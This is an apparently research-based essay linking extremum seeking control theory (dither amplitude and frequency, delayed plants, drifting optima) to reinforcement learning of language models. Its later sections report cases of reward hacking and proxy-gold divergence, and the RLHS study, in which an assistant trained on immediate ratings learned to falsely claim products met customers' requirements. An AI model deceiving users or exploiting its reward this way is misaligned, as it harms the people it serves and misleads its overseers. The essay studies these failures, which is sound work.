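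The shape of the probing wave also affects the offset and the ability to escape local peaks. With a square wave, the slope estimate is [J(û + a) − J(û − a)]/(2a). Its expansion has a larger J‴ term than the sine wave's. Averaging the fourth power of each wave gives the following comparison.

| Dither | Power P | Term added to J′ | Amplitude that removes the low peak of the two-peak curve |
|---|---|---|---|
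| Square | 1 | (a²/6)·J‴ | 0.54 |
| Sine | 1/2 | (a²/8)·J‴ | 0.62 |
| Triangle | 1/3 | (a²/10)·J‴ | 0.69 |

At the same amplitude, the square wave's offset is a third larger than the sine wave's. As the amplitude approaches zero, all three shapes find the peak equally accurately.

The shape of the probing wave sometimes decides which peak the loop finds. Tan and colleagues construct a sixth-order polynomial with its highest peak at −0.8985 and a slightly lower one at 0.8951. As the wave shrinks, the loop's resting point moves to the lower peak if the wave is a sine and to the higher peak if it is square. Choosing the right shape here would require already knowing the curve.

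### Ripples of limited depth

A fixed dither is enough for a guarantee if engineers know that the curve has one main slope with small irregularities on it. Mimmo, Marconi and Notarstefano (2022), in *Uniform non-convex optimisation via Extremum Seeking*, consider a loop that seeks a minimum and assume that the curve stays within a distance A of some function with a single valley. If the dither is large enough relative to A, the averaged estimate ends within one dither amplitude of the lowest point, wherever it starts.

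A short calculation shows how large the dither needs to be when the sides of the valley have a steepness of at least L. As long as the whole dither stays on one side, the underlying slope contributes at least L·a/2 to the average product of output and sine wave. The ripples contribute at most 2A/π, because the average size of a sine wave is 2/π. The slope therefore wins if

a > 4A/(πL)

Deep ripples on a gentle slope need a wide dither, and the guaranteed final error grows with it.

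In one simulation, the curve had its lowest point near 6.28 and was covered with ripples of amplitude 0.25. A dither of 0.5 left the loop stuck in a ripple, while dithers of 0.75 and 1 brought it close to the minimum. A controller following the exact slope would have stopped at about 2.42. The usual first-order approximation, which treats the loop as gradient descent, predicted that the loop would stop there too, so it is unreliable when the dither is large.

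### A reactor with two steady states

In all these examples the plant settles to one output for each input. *On Extremum Seeking in Bioprocesses with Multivalued Cost Functions* (Bastin, Nešić and colleagues, 2009) studies a chemical reactor that can settle to more than one. A pump feeds a substance into a stirred tank, where an enzyme turns it into a product, and the mixture flows out at the same rate. The controller sets the flow rate and tries to maximize the amount of product leaving the tank per unit of time. Too much of the substance inhibits the enzyme, so at some flow rates the reactor has two stable steady states, one productive and one unproductive. Its history determines which one it settles into.

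A graph of output against flow rate therefore has an upper and a lower branch, with the highest output on the upper one. If the reactor starts on the lower branch, the controller climbs to its end, and the reactor has to jump to the upper branch before it can go any further. The simulations gave three different results.

- With a dither of 0.003, the reactor jumped to the upper branch and the controller then climbed to the maximum.
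- With a dither of 0.0015, the reactor stayed on the lower branch.
- With a dither of 0.015, it cycled without settling.

To explain the sticking, Bastin and colleagues treat the averaged motion as a range of possible speeds, because near the end of the lower branch the reactor may be on either branch. If the range includes zero, the loop can stop there. A larger dither adds a definite push that can outweigh the uncertainty. The cycling presumably occurs because the larger dither also carries the flow past the end of the upper branch, so the reactor drops back and the climb begins again.

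The largest of these amplitudes is only ten times the smallest, and both fail. In the two-peak example, the engineer could start with a very large dither and then reduce it, but in the reactor, too large a dither prevents the loop from settling. Nešić describes tuning rules for such plants as an open problem.

### Searching without a slope

A designer who needs the global optimum can use a method that doesn't follow the gradient. Khong, Nešić and colleagues note in *Unified frameworks for sampled-data extremum seeking control* that gradient-based methods can't pick out a global optimum among local ones. The loops above sometimes reach it because a wide dither doesn't measure the gradient of J. Khong and colleagues prove that several sampling methods can get close to the global optimum of a plant that settles, provided the inputs lie in a bounded range. The controller holds each input until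 the output has nearly settled, records the output, and chooses the next input using all the readings so far.

The Piyavskii–Shubert method is one example. If the designer knows that the curve J is nowhere steeper than L, a reading y at input u₁ implies that J(u) is at most y + L·|u − u₁|. Together the readings place a ceiling over the whole curve, and the next sample is taken where the ceiling is highest. *A non-gradient approach to global extremum seeking*, by Nešić, Nguyen and colleagues, adapts this method to dynamic plants. The adapted method requires L but no model of the plant.

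The number of readings needed rises quickly with the number of inputs. On the two-peak curve between −1 and 1.2, where the steepest slope is 3.2, an evenly spaced grid needs 36 readings to guarantee coming within 0.1 of the maximum value. The method often needs fewer because it skips unpromising regions. At the same spacing, a grid over ten inputs has about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ points. Nobody can search the weights of a language model this way, so training depends on local perturbations and whatever smoothing they provide.

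### When training narrows the search

In evolution strategies, the size σ of the random changes to the weights corresponds to the dither amplitude. These methods climb an average of J over nearby weights, as a loop with a wide sine wave climbs J̄. On the two-peak curve, averaging over normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.31 removes the low peak.

In policy-gradient training, the perturbation is the randomness in the agent's own choices. Its width corresponds to the entropy of the policy,

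H = −Σ p·log p

where the sum runs over the possible actions and p is the probability of each. Entropy is zero when the agent always does the same thing. In an extremum seeking loop the dither shrinks only if the designer makes it shrink, but policy-gradient training can reduce the agent's entropy as a by-product of raising J. Reinforcement learning researchers call a severe loss of this kind entropy collapse.

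Policy-gradient training can make an agent less likely to choose the best answer. Suppose an agent chooses between three answers, A, B and C, which earn rewards of 0.6, 1 and 0. Training has brought their probabilities to 0.95, 0.01 and 0.04, so the average reward is 0.58. If the agent has one adjustable weight per answer, the policy gradient for each weight is the answer's probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average. That gives 0.019 for A, 0.0042 for B and −0.023 for C. The weight for A rises more than four times as fast as the weight for B, and because the probabilities must add up to one, the probability of B falls.

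The decline would eventually reverse with exact gradients, once C had almost disappeared. But training works from samples, and an answer that is never sampled can't earn a reward. If the agent gives eight answers to each question, B appears among them about 8% of the time when its probability is 1%, and only 0.8% of the time when its probability is 0.1%. This resembles the run in which the dither started at 1.0 and shrank before the estimate had crossed the valley.

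This account fits what Ba and colleagues and Hayes and colleagues found in 2026, that models trained by reinforcement learning often fell behind when they had several attempts at each question. Testing with a single attempt can hide the loss, because a model that has settled on one good answer scores well.

Developers can keep the search wide by adding β·H to the average reward, where β is the weight given to the entropy H. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(R/β), where R is its reward. In the example, β = 0.5 gives B a probability of 0.63 and an average reward of 0.80, while β = 0.1 raises the probability of B to 0.98. A permanent entropy bonus therefore lowers the average reward, just as a permanent dither lowers the average output, and gradually reducing β serves the same purpose as shrinking the dither.

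### Narrow exploits and useful low peaks

More exploration generally helps an agent find higher values of J. Whether it also helps V depends on which peaks of J are good for V. The control results suggest arguments in both directions, but applying them to agents is an inference, and the experiments above don't settle the question.

Wide probing may protect V by passing over narrow exploits. In the example with the broad and narrow hills, suppose V is the first term alone and the narrow hill at 15 is a measurement error. A perfect global search would go to 15, where J is 0.20 higher than at the broad hill but V is 1.52 lower. A loop with a wide dither that starts near 0 stays on the broad hill, which is also the peak of V. Qiu and colleagues offered a similar explanation for why they saw no hacks in their evolution strategies runs.

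But the narrow peak could equally be the real solution. A program that works only when every line is right may occupy a tiny region of the search space, while vague answers that earn partial credit occupy a large one. Smoothing then favours the vague answers, because it responds only to the width of a peak, which may be unrelated to whether the peak is good for V.

Exploration can also lower V by helping an agent escape a low peak of J. On the two-peak curve, let V = −(u + 0.6)². A loop with a small dither gets stuck at −0.6, where V is at its maximum of 0. A loop that starts with a large dither and shrinks it slowly enough reaches 1, where J is about 0.55 higher and V is −2.56. Even if the slopes of J and V agree everywhere near the low peak, they may disagree on the far side of the valley. Entropy collapse can protect V in the same way as a small dither, because an agent that has stopped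 trying new behaviour also stops finding new exploits. But if the agent has already settled on an exploit, the collapse makes that exploit harder to leave.

Wide probing therefore helps V only if harmful peaks tend to be narrower than useful ones. The flow controller that did not control the flow shows that some exploits are wide enough to remain after the averaging.

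## Whether the resting point is the optimum when effects are delayed

Except for the enzyme reactor, the examples in the previous section assumed that the plant settles immediately, so only the shape of J could make the loop stop in the wrong place. When the plant takes time to respond, the loop can come to rest where J has no peak, even with a tiny dither and a perfect sensor.

### A benefit now and a cost later

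Take a plant whose output depends on the input directly and also on a state x that follows the input with a delay:

dx/dt = −x + u, y = 6u − x² − 9

For constant u, x settles to u and the output settles to −(u − 3)², the curve of the worked example. If the controller raises u and holds it, the benefit 6u rises at once, while the penalty x² grows gradually as x approaches u. A dither reverses before the penalty has fully grown, so the measured response includes all of the benefit but only part of the penalty.

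With a sine wave of frequency ω, the part of x that moves in step with the dither is 1/(1 + ω²) times as large as the dither. For slow learning, the averaged motion of the minimal loop is therefore

dû/dt ≈ (ε/2)·[6 − 2û/(1 + ω²)]

whereas the true slope is 6 − 2û. The loop comes to rest at

û = 3·(1 + ω²)

At ω = 0.1 the resting point is 3.03, a negligible error. At ω = 1 it is 6, where the settled output is −9, no better than at the starting point û = 0. At ω = 2 it is 15, where the settled output is −144. The amplitude a doesn't appear in the formula, so a smaller dither doesn't bring the resting point closer to the optimum.

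Delay alone doesn't cause the error. The plant dx/dt = −x + u, y = −(x − 3)² has the same lag and steady-state curve, but the loop rests at 3 whatever the frequency. In this plant the input affects the output only through x, so the lag weakens the input's benefits and drawbacks equally.

### An error that a smaller dither doesn't remove

Chioua, Srinivasan and colleagues (2007), in *Effect of Excitation Frequency in Perturbation-Based Extremum Seeking Methods*, prove a general version of this result. The distance between the resting point and the optimum is

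αa² + βω² + smaller terms

where α and β depend on the plant. The first term is the familiar bias from a lopsided curve. The second remains however small the dither becomes. It is quadratic because two effects multiply. At the optimum, a lasting change in the input has no first-order effect, so the response to a slow dither is small, roughly in proportion to ω. That response is also almost exactly a quarter of a cycle out of step with the dither, and the fraction of it that is in step is again proportional to ω.

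The simulated system is a stirred tank in which substance A turns into product B, and B turns into by-product C. Some of A is also lost to a side reaction. The controller is designed to maximize the concentration of B by setting the dilution rate, which is the flow through the tank divided by its volume. The true optimum is a dilution rate of 24.016 per hour.

| Dither frequency (cycles per hour) | Resting point (per hour) | Distance from the optimum |
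|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 24.019 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 23.875 | 0.141 |
| 1 | 23.324 | 0.692 |
| 2 | 20.842 | 3.174 |
| 3.16 | 14.585 | 9.431 |

Doubling the frequency from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the error by 4.9, and doubling it again multiplies the error by 4.6. The ω² term alone would multiply it by four each time. Even the fastest of these dithers looks slow compared with the plant, since one cycle takes 19 minutes and the concentrations near the optimum adjust with a time constant of about 75 seconds.

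In the last row, the flow is 39% too low, but the curve is fairly flat, so the concentration of B calculated from the model's equations is only about 6% below its maximum.

The output signal can reveal a false resting point. At a true peak, the output falls whichever way the input moves, so it oscillates at twice the dither frequency. Chioua and colleagues saw a strong oscillation at this doubled frequency with their slowest dither. With their fastest, the output oscillated at the dither frequency, a quarter of a cycle out of step with the dither.

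The ω² term disappears if the plant is a static curve in series with linear dynamics, as in the second plant above. Control engineers call these Hammerstein or Wiener models, depending on which part comes first. The slope of the static curve multiplies the whole response, and this slope is zero at the peak, so a small dither has no first-order effect there at any frequency. The error vanishes as the dither amplitude a shrinks, and if the curve is symmetric, the loop can rest exactly on the peak.

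For other plants, greater accuracy requires a slower dither, which slows learning. The 1958 article that *Extremum Seeking Control* revisits already described multiple time lags as an obstacle.

### The phase-lag condition

Chioua and colleagues' theorem describes a resting point near the optimum. In *Multiple Stationary Solutions to the Extremum Seeking Control Problem*, Trollberg and Jacobsen asked where else a loop can rest. They had simulated a wastewater process in which bacteria remove ammonium and the controller sets the dissolved oxygen level. The bacterial film responds so slowly that a dither slower than the film's response would be impractical. A faster loop could find a good setting, but from some starting points it settled far from the optimum.

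Their condition for a resting point follows from a short calculation. Suppose the estimate has stopped at û and the dither is small. The plant then behaves almost linearly, and its output oscillates at the dither frequency with some gain g and phase shift φ:

y ≈ J(û) + a·g·sin(ωt + φ)

Multiplying by sin(ωt) gives

J(û)·sin(ωt) + (a·g/2)·[cos φ − cos(2ωt + φ)]

Over a full cycle, only the term with cos φ survives. The estimate therefore stays where it is only if

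g·cos φ = 0

One possibility is g = 0, which means that the plant doesn't respond to the dither. This happens at the peak of a Hammerstein or Wiener model. The other is that φ is a quarter of a cycle, or 90°, plus any number of half cycles. Trollberg and Jacobsen call this the phase-lag condition. The slope J′(û) doesn't appear in it. (If the loop has a high-pass filter, the filter's phase shift counts towards φ.)

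A slow dither meets the condition near a peak, where φ changes from nearly zero below the peak to nearly 180° above it. The slower the dither, the closer to the peak φ passes through 90°. But phase lag also has other causes, such as the time material takes to pass through a reactor, and these can bring it to 90° at a setting unrelated to the peak.

The loop stays at such a setting if the average push changes from upward to downward as û increases, because nearby estimates then return to it. If the push changes the other way, the resting point is unstable and nobody will observe the loop resting there, but it still separates the starting points that lead to the optimum from those that don't.

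Trollberg and Jacobsen illustrated this with a tubular bioreactor whose yield has a single peak of 0.915. With a dither frequency of 0.05 radians per minute, the loop has three resting points, with yields of 0.913 (stable), 0.226 (unstable) and 0.033 (stable). Each dither cycle lasts about two hours, while the reactor's main time constant is about five minutes, so an engineer might well think the dither slow enough. Below 0.035 radians per minute, only the high-yield resting point remained within the range of inputs they examined.

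### One peak and five resting points

Slowing the dither doesn't always work so well. Trollberg and Jacobsen (2018), in *Non-Uniqueness of Stationary Solutions in Extremum Seeking Control*, model a tube through which liquid flows while A turns into B and B slowly turns into C. The controller sets the liquid's velocity. If the liquid moves too fast, much of A leaves unconverted, and if it moves too slowly, too much of B turns into C. The steady-state curve has one peak. With a dither of frequency 0.4 and amplitude 0.001, the loop has five stationary solutions (steady motions in which the estimate has stopped moving on average). Three are stable, and only one of those is near the peak.

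The false stable points arise because of how long the liquid stays in the tube. At the peak it stays for about 4 time units, while one dither cycle takes 15.7. If the flow is slow enough for the liquid to stay a whole cycle, every portion goes through a complete rise and fall in velocity. The dither then barely changes how long any portion stays, so the output hardly responds and the estimate stops moving. When the liquid stays for between half a cycle and a whole cycle, the in-step response has the wrong sign, and the controller slows the flow when it should speed it up. Solving the phase-lag condition for this model gives two false stable points, at stays of about one and two cycles. The concentration of B is about 0.75 at the first and 0.55 at the second, compared with 0.92 at the peak.

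Slowing the dither doesn't remove these false resting points, because the input also changes how fast the plant responds. If the dither frequency is halved, each cycle takes twice as long, but the liquid also stays in the plant twice as long at half the flow, so the false resting points move to slower flows. Trollberg and Jacobsen found that multiple solutions persisted as they lowered the frequency towards zero.

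This doesn't contradict the semi-global theorem, which assumes that one bound on the settling time covers every input. The tube has no such bound, because the time liquid spends in it grows without limit as the velocity approaches zero. An engineer can supply one by setting a minimum velocity. With a minimum of 0.05, no liquid stays longer than 20 time units. The false resting points then lie outside the permitted range if the dither frequency is below about 0.16, so that half a cycle lasts more than 20 units. But the engineer has to know how slow the plant can become, and extremum seeking is attractive largely because it requires so little knowledge of the plant.

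Another remedy is to begin with a fairly fast dither and slow it down after the loop has settled. Trollberg and Jacobsen, in *On Bifurcations of the Zero Dynamics*, argued that this would guarantee that the loop approaches the optimum if J has a single peak, because only one resting point would remain as the frequency approached zero. Their later example weakens that argument. Slowing the dither makes a loop that is already near the peak more accurate, but in the tube, a loop at a false resting point would follow that point to ever slower flows as the dither slowed.

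The results of Karafyllis and Krstić on periodic solutions don't resolve this problem, because they don't cover plants with internal dynamics.

### Feedback that arrives before the consequences

The training methods discussed so far don't use a repeating dither on a plant that is still settling, so the phase-lag condition doesn't apply to them. The error in the first example doesn't depend on a sine wave, though. Suppose a method starts from the settled state, makes a small change to u, and scores the result after waiting for a time W. The score includes all of the benefit but only a fraction 1 − exp(−W) of the cost, so the method comes to rest at

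û = 3/(1 − exp(−W))

The method settles at u = 4.75 with a wait of one time unit, 3.16 with a wait of three, and 3.02 with a wait of five. With no wait, it never stops raising u.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people usually judge an answer soon after reading it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* makes the general objection that such judgments can mislead when consequences come later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this objection with a shopping assistant. A second language model played each customer, who had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chose among three products whose features only the assistant could see. The customer's utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

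They trained Llama-2-7b, a small open language model, with a standard policy-gradient method. When the customer gave a rating right after the conversation, the average rating rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while utility fell to −0.71. The assistant had learned to claim that products met requirements they didn't meet. In the second version, the customer gave a rating only after learning whether the purchase met the requirement. Utility reached 0.18, and the average rating was 0.41.

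Liang and colleagues also tested the effect on 200 people, using a slightly larger model and a training method that learns directly from pairs of answers.

| Result for human customers | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
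| Share who regretted their decision | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two assistants received nearly the same immediate ratings, though one left its customers much worse off. This is good evidence that early feedback can train an agent towards the wrong behaviour, at least where the researchers defined the customer's interests and the outcome was a single purchase.

The mechanism differs from the one in the plant, where a fast dither misses the delayed effects but the controller can change the sensor's reading only through the plant. A customer who rates an assistant early has to predict the outcome, and the assistant's own words shape that prediction. Rating after the outcome is known removes this influence. Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes during training instead of waiting for real ones, and the simulation didn't depend on what the assistant had claimed. Utility reached 0.12 even when the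 simulator was the untrained assistant's own small model, which was less accurate.

They also prove how the error shrinks with the wait. Suppose the evaluator sees N further steps of consequences, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. The error in comparing two assistants is then at most

γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ)

times the range of the reward for one step. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 9 when N = 0, 3.1 when N = 10 and just under 0.1 when N = 43. With γ = 0.99, it takes nearly 700 steps to get below 0.1. The evaluator must wait longer when distant consequences matter more, much as an engineer needs a slower dither for a slower plant.

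Some consequences may take years to appear. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that training on momentary satisfaction ignores gradual changes in users, such as loss of skill or growing dependence. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI first raised productivity and then gradually eroded expertise. Their paper is a review and an argument rather than an experiment, and they don't claim that training is the only cause of such effects.

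### What waiting costs

Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) encountered the problem in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, while training an agent to buy produce for a simulated wholesaler over 90 days. They first rewarded single decisions about restocking onions. The reward rose, but the value of the business over the full 90 days fell. Large orders of one item earned more reward, which didn't account for their later effects on delivery fees, spoilage and the cash available for other goods.

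They then graded the agent on everything up to the last day. To make this practical, they restored a recorded business to a morning between day 60 and day 85 and let the agent continue from there four times. A continuation earned a reward if it made more profit than the original run did from the same morning. On a business the agent had not seen in training, the trained version reversed its decisions to protect customers from short deliveries 1.0 times per quarter, compared with 5.8 for the untrained version. Its average result was $1,489 better, with a standard error of $1,133, so the gain in profit is uncertain. Both versions still lost money.

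The delayed reward was also less informative. In 8 of the 16 groups of four continuations, all four received the same reward, so those groups provided no training signal.

Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, found a similar weakness with a mental health chatbot. They trained a model to predict users' later behaviour and used it to pick the best of four candidate replies. Predictions of whether the user would return days later hardly differed between candidates. The chosen reply's median advantage was 0.010, compared with 0.140 for a weighted combination of 26 signals, most of them nearer in time. In simulated conversations, selecting for return alone raised predicted retention by 0.78 percentage points, while selecting for the combination raised it by 1.54.

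But a single early signal could mislead. Selecting only for user agreement raised predicted retention by 1.47 points, almost as much as selecting for the combination did, but users wrote shorter messages and disclosed less. Selecting for long messages increased signs of distress.

Zhu and colleagues then trained a chatbot on the combination and compared it with the existing one for three weeks, with about 6,700 real users in each group. The new chatbot raised the share of users who returned after one day by 2.15 points and the share who returned after seven days by 2.60 points. Early signals can therefore help raise a later outcome if designers choose and balance them well. The test doesn't establish that users' mental health improved, because retention is itself a proxy and the researchers couldn't measure changes in depression at that scale.

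An agent that understands delayed effects might allow for them without being trained to, which an extremum seeking controller cannot do. The evidence from the wholesale simulator is discouraging. In some versions, customers reduced their orders after short deliveries. Nine leading models played 323 quarters of these versions. They wrote down the connection between short deliveries and reduced orders in 69 quarters, and in only 12 of those did they also protect all their customers within three mornings of writing it down.

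Rewarding later outcomes is also risky, because it gives the agent a reason to plan multi-step strategies, including ones that exploit the score. *MONA* (2025) therefore recommends optimizing only the immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much each action improves future prospects. An agent trained this way has no incentive to pursue a long scheme that the overseer doesn't understand. But its results depend on the overseer's forecasts, and in the shopping experiment the assistant earned high ratings by distorting its customers' forecasts, so the overseer would need information about consequences that doesn't come from the agent.

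## What happens when the optimum, the sensor or the proxy drifts

So far the curves J and V have stayed fixed while the controller learned. In practice, changes in sunlight shift the best operating point of a solar panel, sensors lose their calibration, and chatbot users want different things from one year to the next. A controller that keeps adjusting seems better able to cope with such changes than a setting chosen once, but whether it does depends on what is changing.

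### A peak that moves

Let the peak of the worked example move at a constant speed v, so that J = −(u − p)² with p = 3 + vt. As long as the peak hardly moves within one dither cycle, averaging works as before and gives

dû/dt = ε·(p − û)

Write L for the lag, p − û. The peak moves ahead at speed v while the estimate closes the gap at speed εL, so

dL/dt = v − εL

and the lag settles at v/ε. With v = 0.001 and ε = 0.01 it is 0.1, which lowers the output by 0.01. The lag can't vanish, because the controller moves only when it measures a slope, and it measures no slope at the peak. It has to stay behind in order to keep moving.

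Raising ε to 0.1 would cut the lag to 0.01, but learning too fast for the plant can make the loop unstable, as in the simulation by Tan, Nešić and Mareels. The slower the plant, therefore, the more slowly the optimum must move for the loop to follow it. In the earlier example with a, δ and ω all at 0.1, learning took about 10,000 times as long as the plant took to settle. The lag is the distance the peak travels in one learning time, so to keep the lag below 0.1, the peak must move less than 0.00001 in the time the plant takes to settle.

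Lowering the gain increases the lag. If ε fades as 1/t, much as it does in schemes that reach a fixed optimum exactly, the lag approaches vt/2. The estimate then moves at half the speed of the peak and keeps falling further behind. A language model with frozen weights corresponds to ε = 0, so its lag grows at the peak's full speed, v.

According to *Perfect Tracking of Time-Varying Optimum by Extremum Seeking* (2024), earlier designs reached only a small neighbourhood of a moving optimum. Yilmaz and colleagues remove the remaining error with gains that grow over time. This fits the formula, because v/ε shrinks as ε rises. A peak that moves away faster also requires a dither whose frequency keeps rising. Their theory limits how quickly the optimum may move and accelerate. In their main problem the output responds to the input immediately, whereas a plant that needs time to settle could not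 follow an ever faster dither.

### A sensor that settles slowly, or never

If the peak stays at 3 but the sensor's zero point drifts, so that the reading is J + ct, the extra term makes the estimate swing by εct/(aω) within each cycle but doesn't push it in either direction on average. With a = 0.1, ω = 10 and ε = 0.01, an offset that has grown to 100 produces swings of 1 in each direction. A high-pass filter solves this because it turns a steadily rising offset into a constant one.

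Slow sensors are harder to deal with. Ghods and Krstić (2009), in *Extremum Seeking With Very Slow or Drifting Sensors*, consider a metal-oxide gas sensor whose reading takes about 120 seconds to settle. They model it as

dy/dt = −κy + b·J

where J is the gas concentration at the sensor. Tests with ethanol gave κ = 0.046 and b = 0.037. With a dither of 30 radians per second, the reading oscillates 89.9° behind the concentration. By the phase-lag condition of the previous section, an ordinary loop would then receive almost no usable signal at any position, whether or not it was near the peak.

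Ghods and Krstić make use of the slowness. A slow sensor accumulates its input almost as an integrator does, and an extremum seeking loop needs an integrator anyway. They rearrange the loop so that the sensor does this work:

û = k·[y·sin(ωt) − ω·∫ y·cos(ωt) dt]

Differentiating this produces two terms in y·cos(ωt), which cancel and leave

dû/dt = k·(dy/dt)·sin(ωt)

If κ is zero, dy/dt equals b·J, and the equation reduces to the minimal loop. If κ is small, the term −κy changes so little within a cycle that it averages out. Either way, the speed of convergence doesn't depend on how long the reading takes to settle.

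In the simulation, the sensor moved along a pipe, starting three metres from a leak, and found the leak in less than 6 seconds, long before its reading had settled. The convergence proofs also cover κ = 0, when the reading never settles and eventually goes to infinity. They assume one input and a quadratic curve.

With such a sensor, the level of the signal doesn't show whether the controller has succeeded. One simulation in the paper uses J = 1 − 0.5u² and b = 1. At the peak, the reading rises by about 1 per unit of time. With a controller stuck at u = 1, it rises half as fast. The stuck controller's reading is therefore 15 after 30 time units, while a successful controller's is 10 after 10 time units. An operator who looked only at these levels would prefer the stuck controller. The useful information is in how the reading's rate of change varies with the dither.

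### A push on the state

Drift can also act directly on the thing that the controller moves, as wind does on a vehicle. Montenbruck, Dürr and colleagues, in *Extremum Seeking with Drift*, study a system

dx/dt = f(x) + u

where f is the push and the controller tries to minimize a measured function P. For fast dithers, the average motion is

dz/dt = f(z) − k·∇P(z)

The system settles where the push balances the controller's pull, which is generally not at the minimum of P. With P = (x − 3)² and a constant push d, it settles d/(2k) away from the minimum. The lag behind a moving peak arises in the same way, because a stationary estimate moves backwards at speed v relative to the peak.

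Montenbruck and colleagues tune the loop in two steps. They first raise k until the averaged system ends close enough to the minimum, then raise ω until the real system follows the averaged one. In their example, the controller must bring a point in the plane to a circle of radius 1 while the drift pushes the point outwards. Raising ω brought the point closer to the circle when k was 2, but with k = 1 the point still missed the circle even at ω = 400.

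The averaged equation explains why. For the distance r from the centre it is

dr/dt = r² − k·(r² − r)

and the resting distance is k/(k − 1). With k = 1 there is no resting distance, and r grows without limit. With k = 2 the point rests at 2, and getting within 0.1 of the circle takes a k of at least 11. A higher ω only brings the real path closer to this averaged one. An engineer who doesn't know f can still choose k from a bound on how strong the push might be.

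The stray sensor oscillation that shifted the minimal loop's resting point also acts as a steady push. Suttner and Dashkovskiy (2020), in *Robustness properties of a large-amplitude, high-frequency extremum seeking control scheme*, added a square wave of size 0.1 to the reading of a loop climbing −x²/2. The wave pushed the loop steadily to one side when its frequency equalled the dither's, but had almost no effect at √2 times that frequency. For their settings, averaging puts the resting point about 0.5 from the peak, which is twice the dither's amplitude.

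On that curve the slope steepens with distance, so the loop eventually reaches a balance. Suttner and Dashkovskiy also simulated a vehicle seeking the source of a signal that fades with distance. Far from the source the slope is weak, and a steady push can outweigh it. A resonant disturbance of only 2.5% of the signal's maximum drove the vehicle away permanently. That run used a small dither amplitude a, which amplifies the disturbance, as in the minimal loop. In one common design a shrinks as 1/√ω, so raising the frequency ω to gain accuracy also makes the loop more vulnerable.

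Their remedy is to keep the dither amplitude, a, fixed. They prove that the loop then tolerates disturbances at the dither frequency. If the slope keeps growing with distance from the peak, the guarantee holds for bounded disturbances of any size, though the final error depends on that size. If the signal fades with distance, the guarantee covers only small disturbances. A larger a also makes the loop less accurate when there is no disturbance.

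### A proxy that moves away from the target

In the cases above, the designer still wanted the peak of J. Suppose instead that V = −(u − 3)² stays fixed while the peak of J moves to the right at v = 0.001. The estimate starts at 3 with ε = 0.01. After 1,000 time units, the peak of J is at 4 and the estimate is at 3.9. The table compares this with a system whose input is held at 3 and with the ordinary case, where the peaks of V and J move together.

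| After 1,000 time units | J | V, if its peak moved with J's | V, if its peak stayed at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller running | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.81 |
| Input frozen at 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Continual feedback preserves almost all of V when the two peaks move together, but it lowers V when only J's peak moves. By 3,000 time units in the second case, V has fallen to −8.41, while J is still −0.01.

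The controller receives the same readings in both cases, so no way of processing J could tell them apart. If the input is frozen, J falls, and an operator can see that something has changed. A running controller removes that sign by keeping J high. Someone then has to measure V, or something else that varies with V, to discover the problem.

### Reward models that lose accuracy

A reward model is often trained on answers from an early version of the policy and then left unchanged, while the policy starts giving answers unlike any in that training data. The resulting error depends on the input, not on time, but to someone watching the score during training it looks like the last column of the table, where V falls but J does not.

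Researchers usually measure V with a "gold" score from a stronger model or a more careful procedure, because human judgment is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes a run in which the policy's rating by its own reward model rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. The paper cautions that both ratings come from automated judges, so their divergence doesn't establish that people would see a decline in quality.

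*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern with rewards based on rubrics (written lists of criteria). On medical questions, the proxy and gold scores rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The gold score then slipped back while the proxy kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. Because the early improvement was real, a developer who checked the reward model during the first 200 steps would have found nothing wrong.

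A more accurate reward model may stay reliable for longer. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small model against a judge whose stated probabilities matched how often answers were correct. Over 100 steps and 25,600 answers, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy, even though the judge's calibration data did not include the policy's new answers. But these questions had an answer key, which makes correctness easier to judge than the quality of advice. The run also ended well before the step at which the medical scores diverged, though steps in different experiments aren't equivalent, so that comparison is only suggestive.

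Collecting more preference data from the original model doesn't solve the problem. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that even unlimited data of this kind yields the reward model that best fits the original model's answers. Unless the reward model can represent human preferences perfectly, different parameters will generally fit the current policy's answers better.

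### Refreshing the reward model

The obvious remedy is to recalibrate the sensor as the policy moves. Ackermann and colleagues do this without new labels, by giving more weight to those old comparisons that the current policy would be likelier to produce. If π₁ is the original model and πᵢ the current one, a comparison between answers A and B receives the weight

πᵢ(A)·πᵢ(B) / (π₁(A)·π₁(B))

They retrain the reward model with these weights, train the policy further, and repeat. On a summarization task with a one-billion-parameter model, summaries from standard training beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, according to a larger reward model. Summaries from their method beat them 73.6% of the time.

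The reweighting probably explains only part of this. The raw weights vary so wildly that Ackermann and colleagues raise them to the power 0.001, so a comparison that has become a million times more likely counts at most about 1.4% more. Their method also changes the penalty that keeps the policy close to an earlier model, using the latest version as the reference instead of the original. In a separate experiment with one run per method, standard training scored 59.6%, changing only the reference model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Changing the reference model therefore produced about two thirds of the gain without refreshing the reward model.

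*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) collected new preferences in each of four rounds, using a large reward model in place of human raters. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round. Policies that moved far from the original model ended with negative gold scores in the first round but no longer did by the fourth. Keeping all the old comparisons alongside the new ones worked best. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some exploitation of the reward model remained after the fourth under every design.

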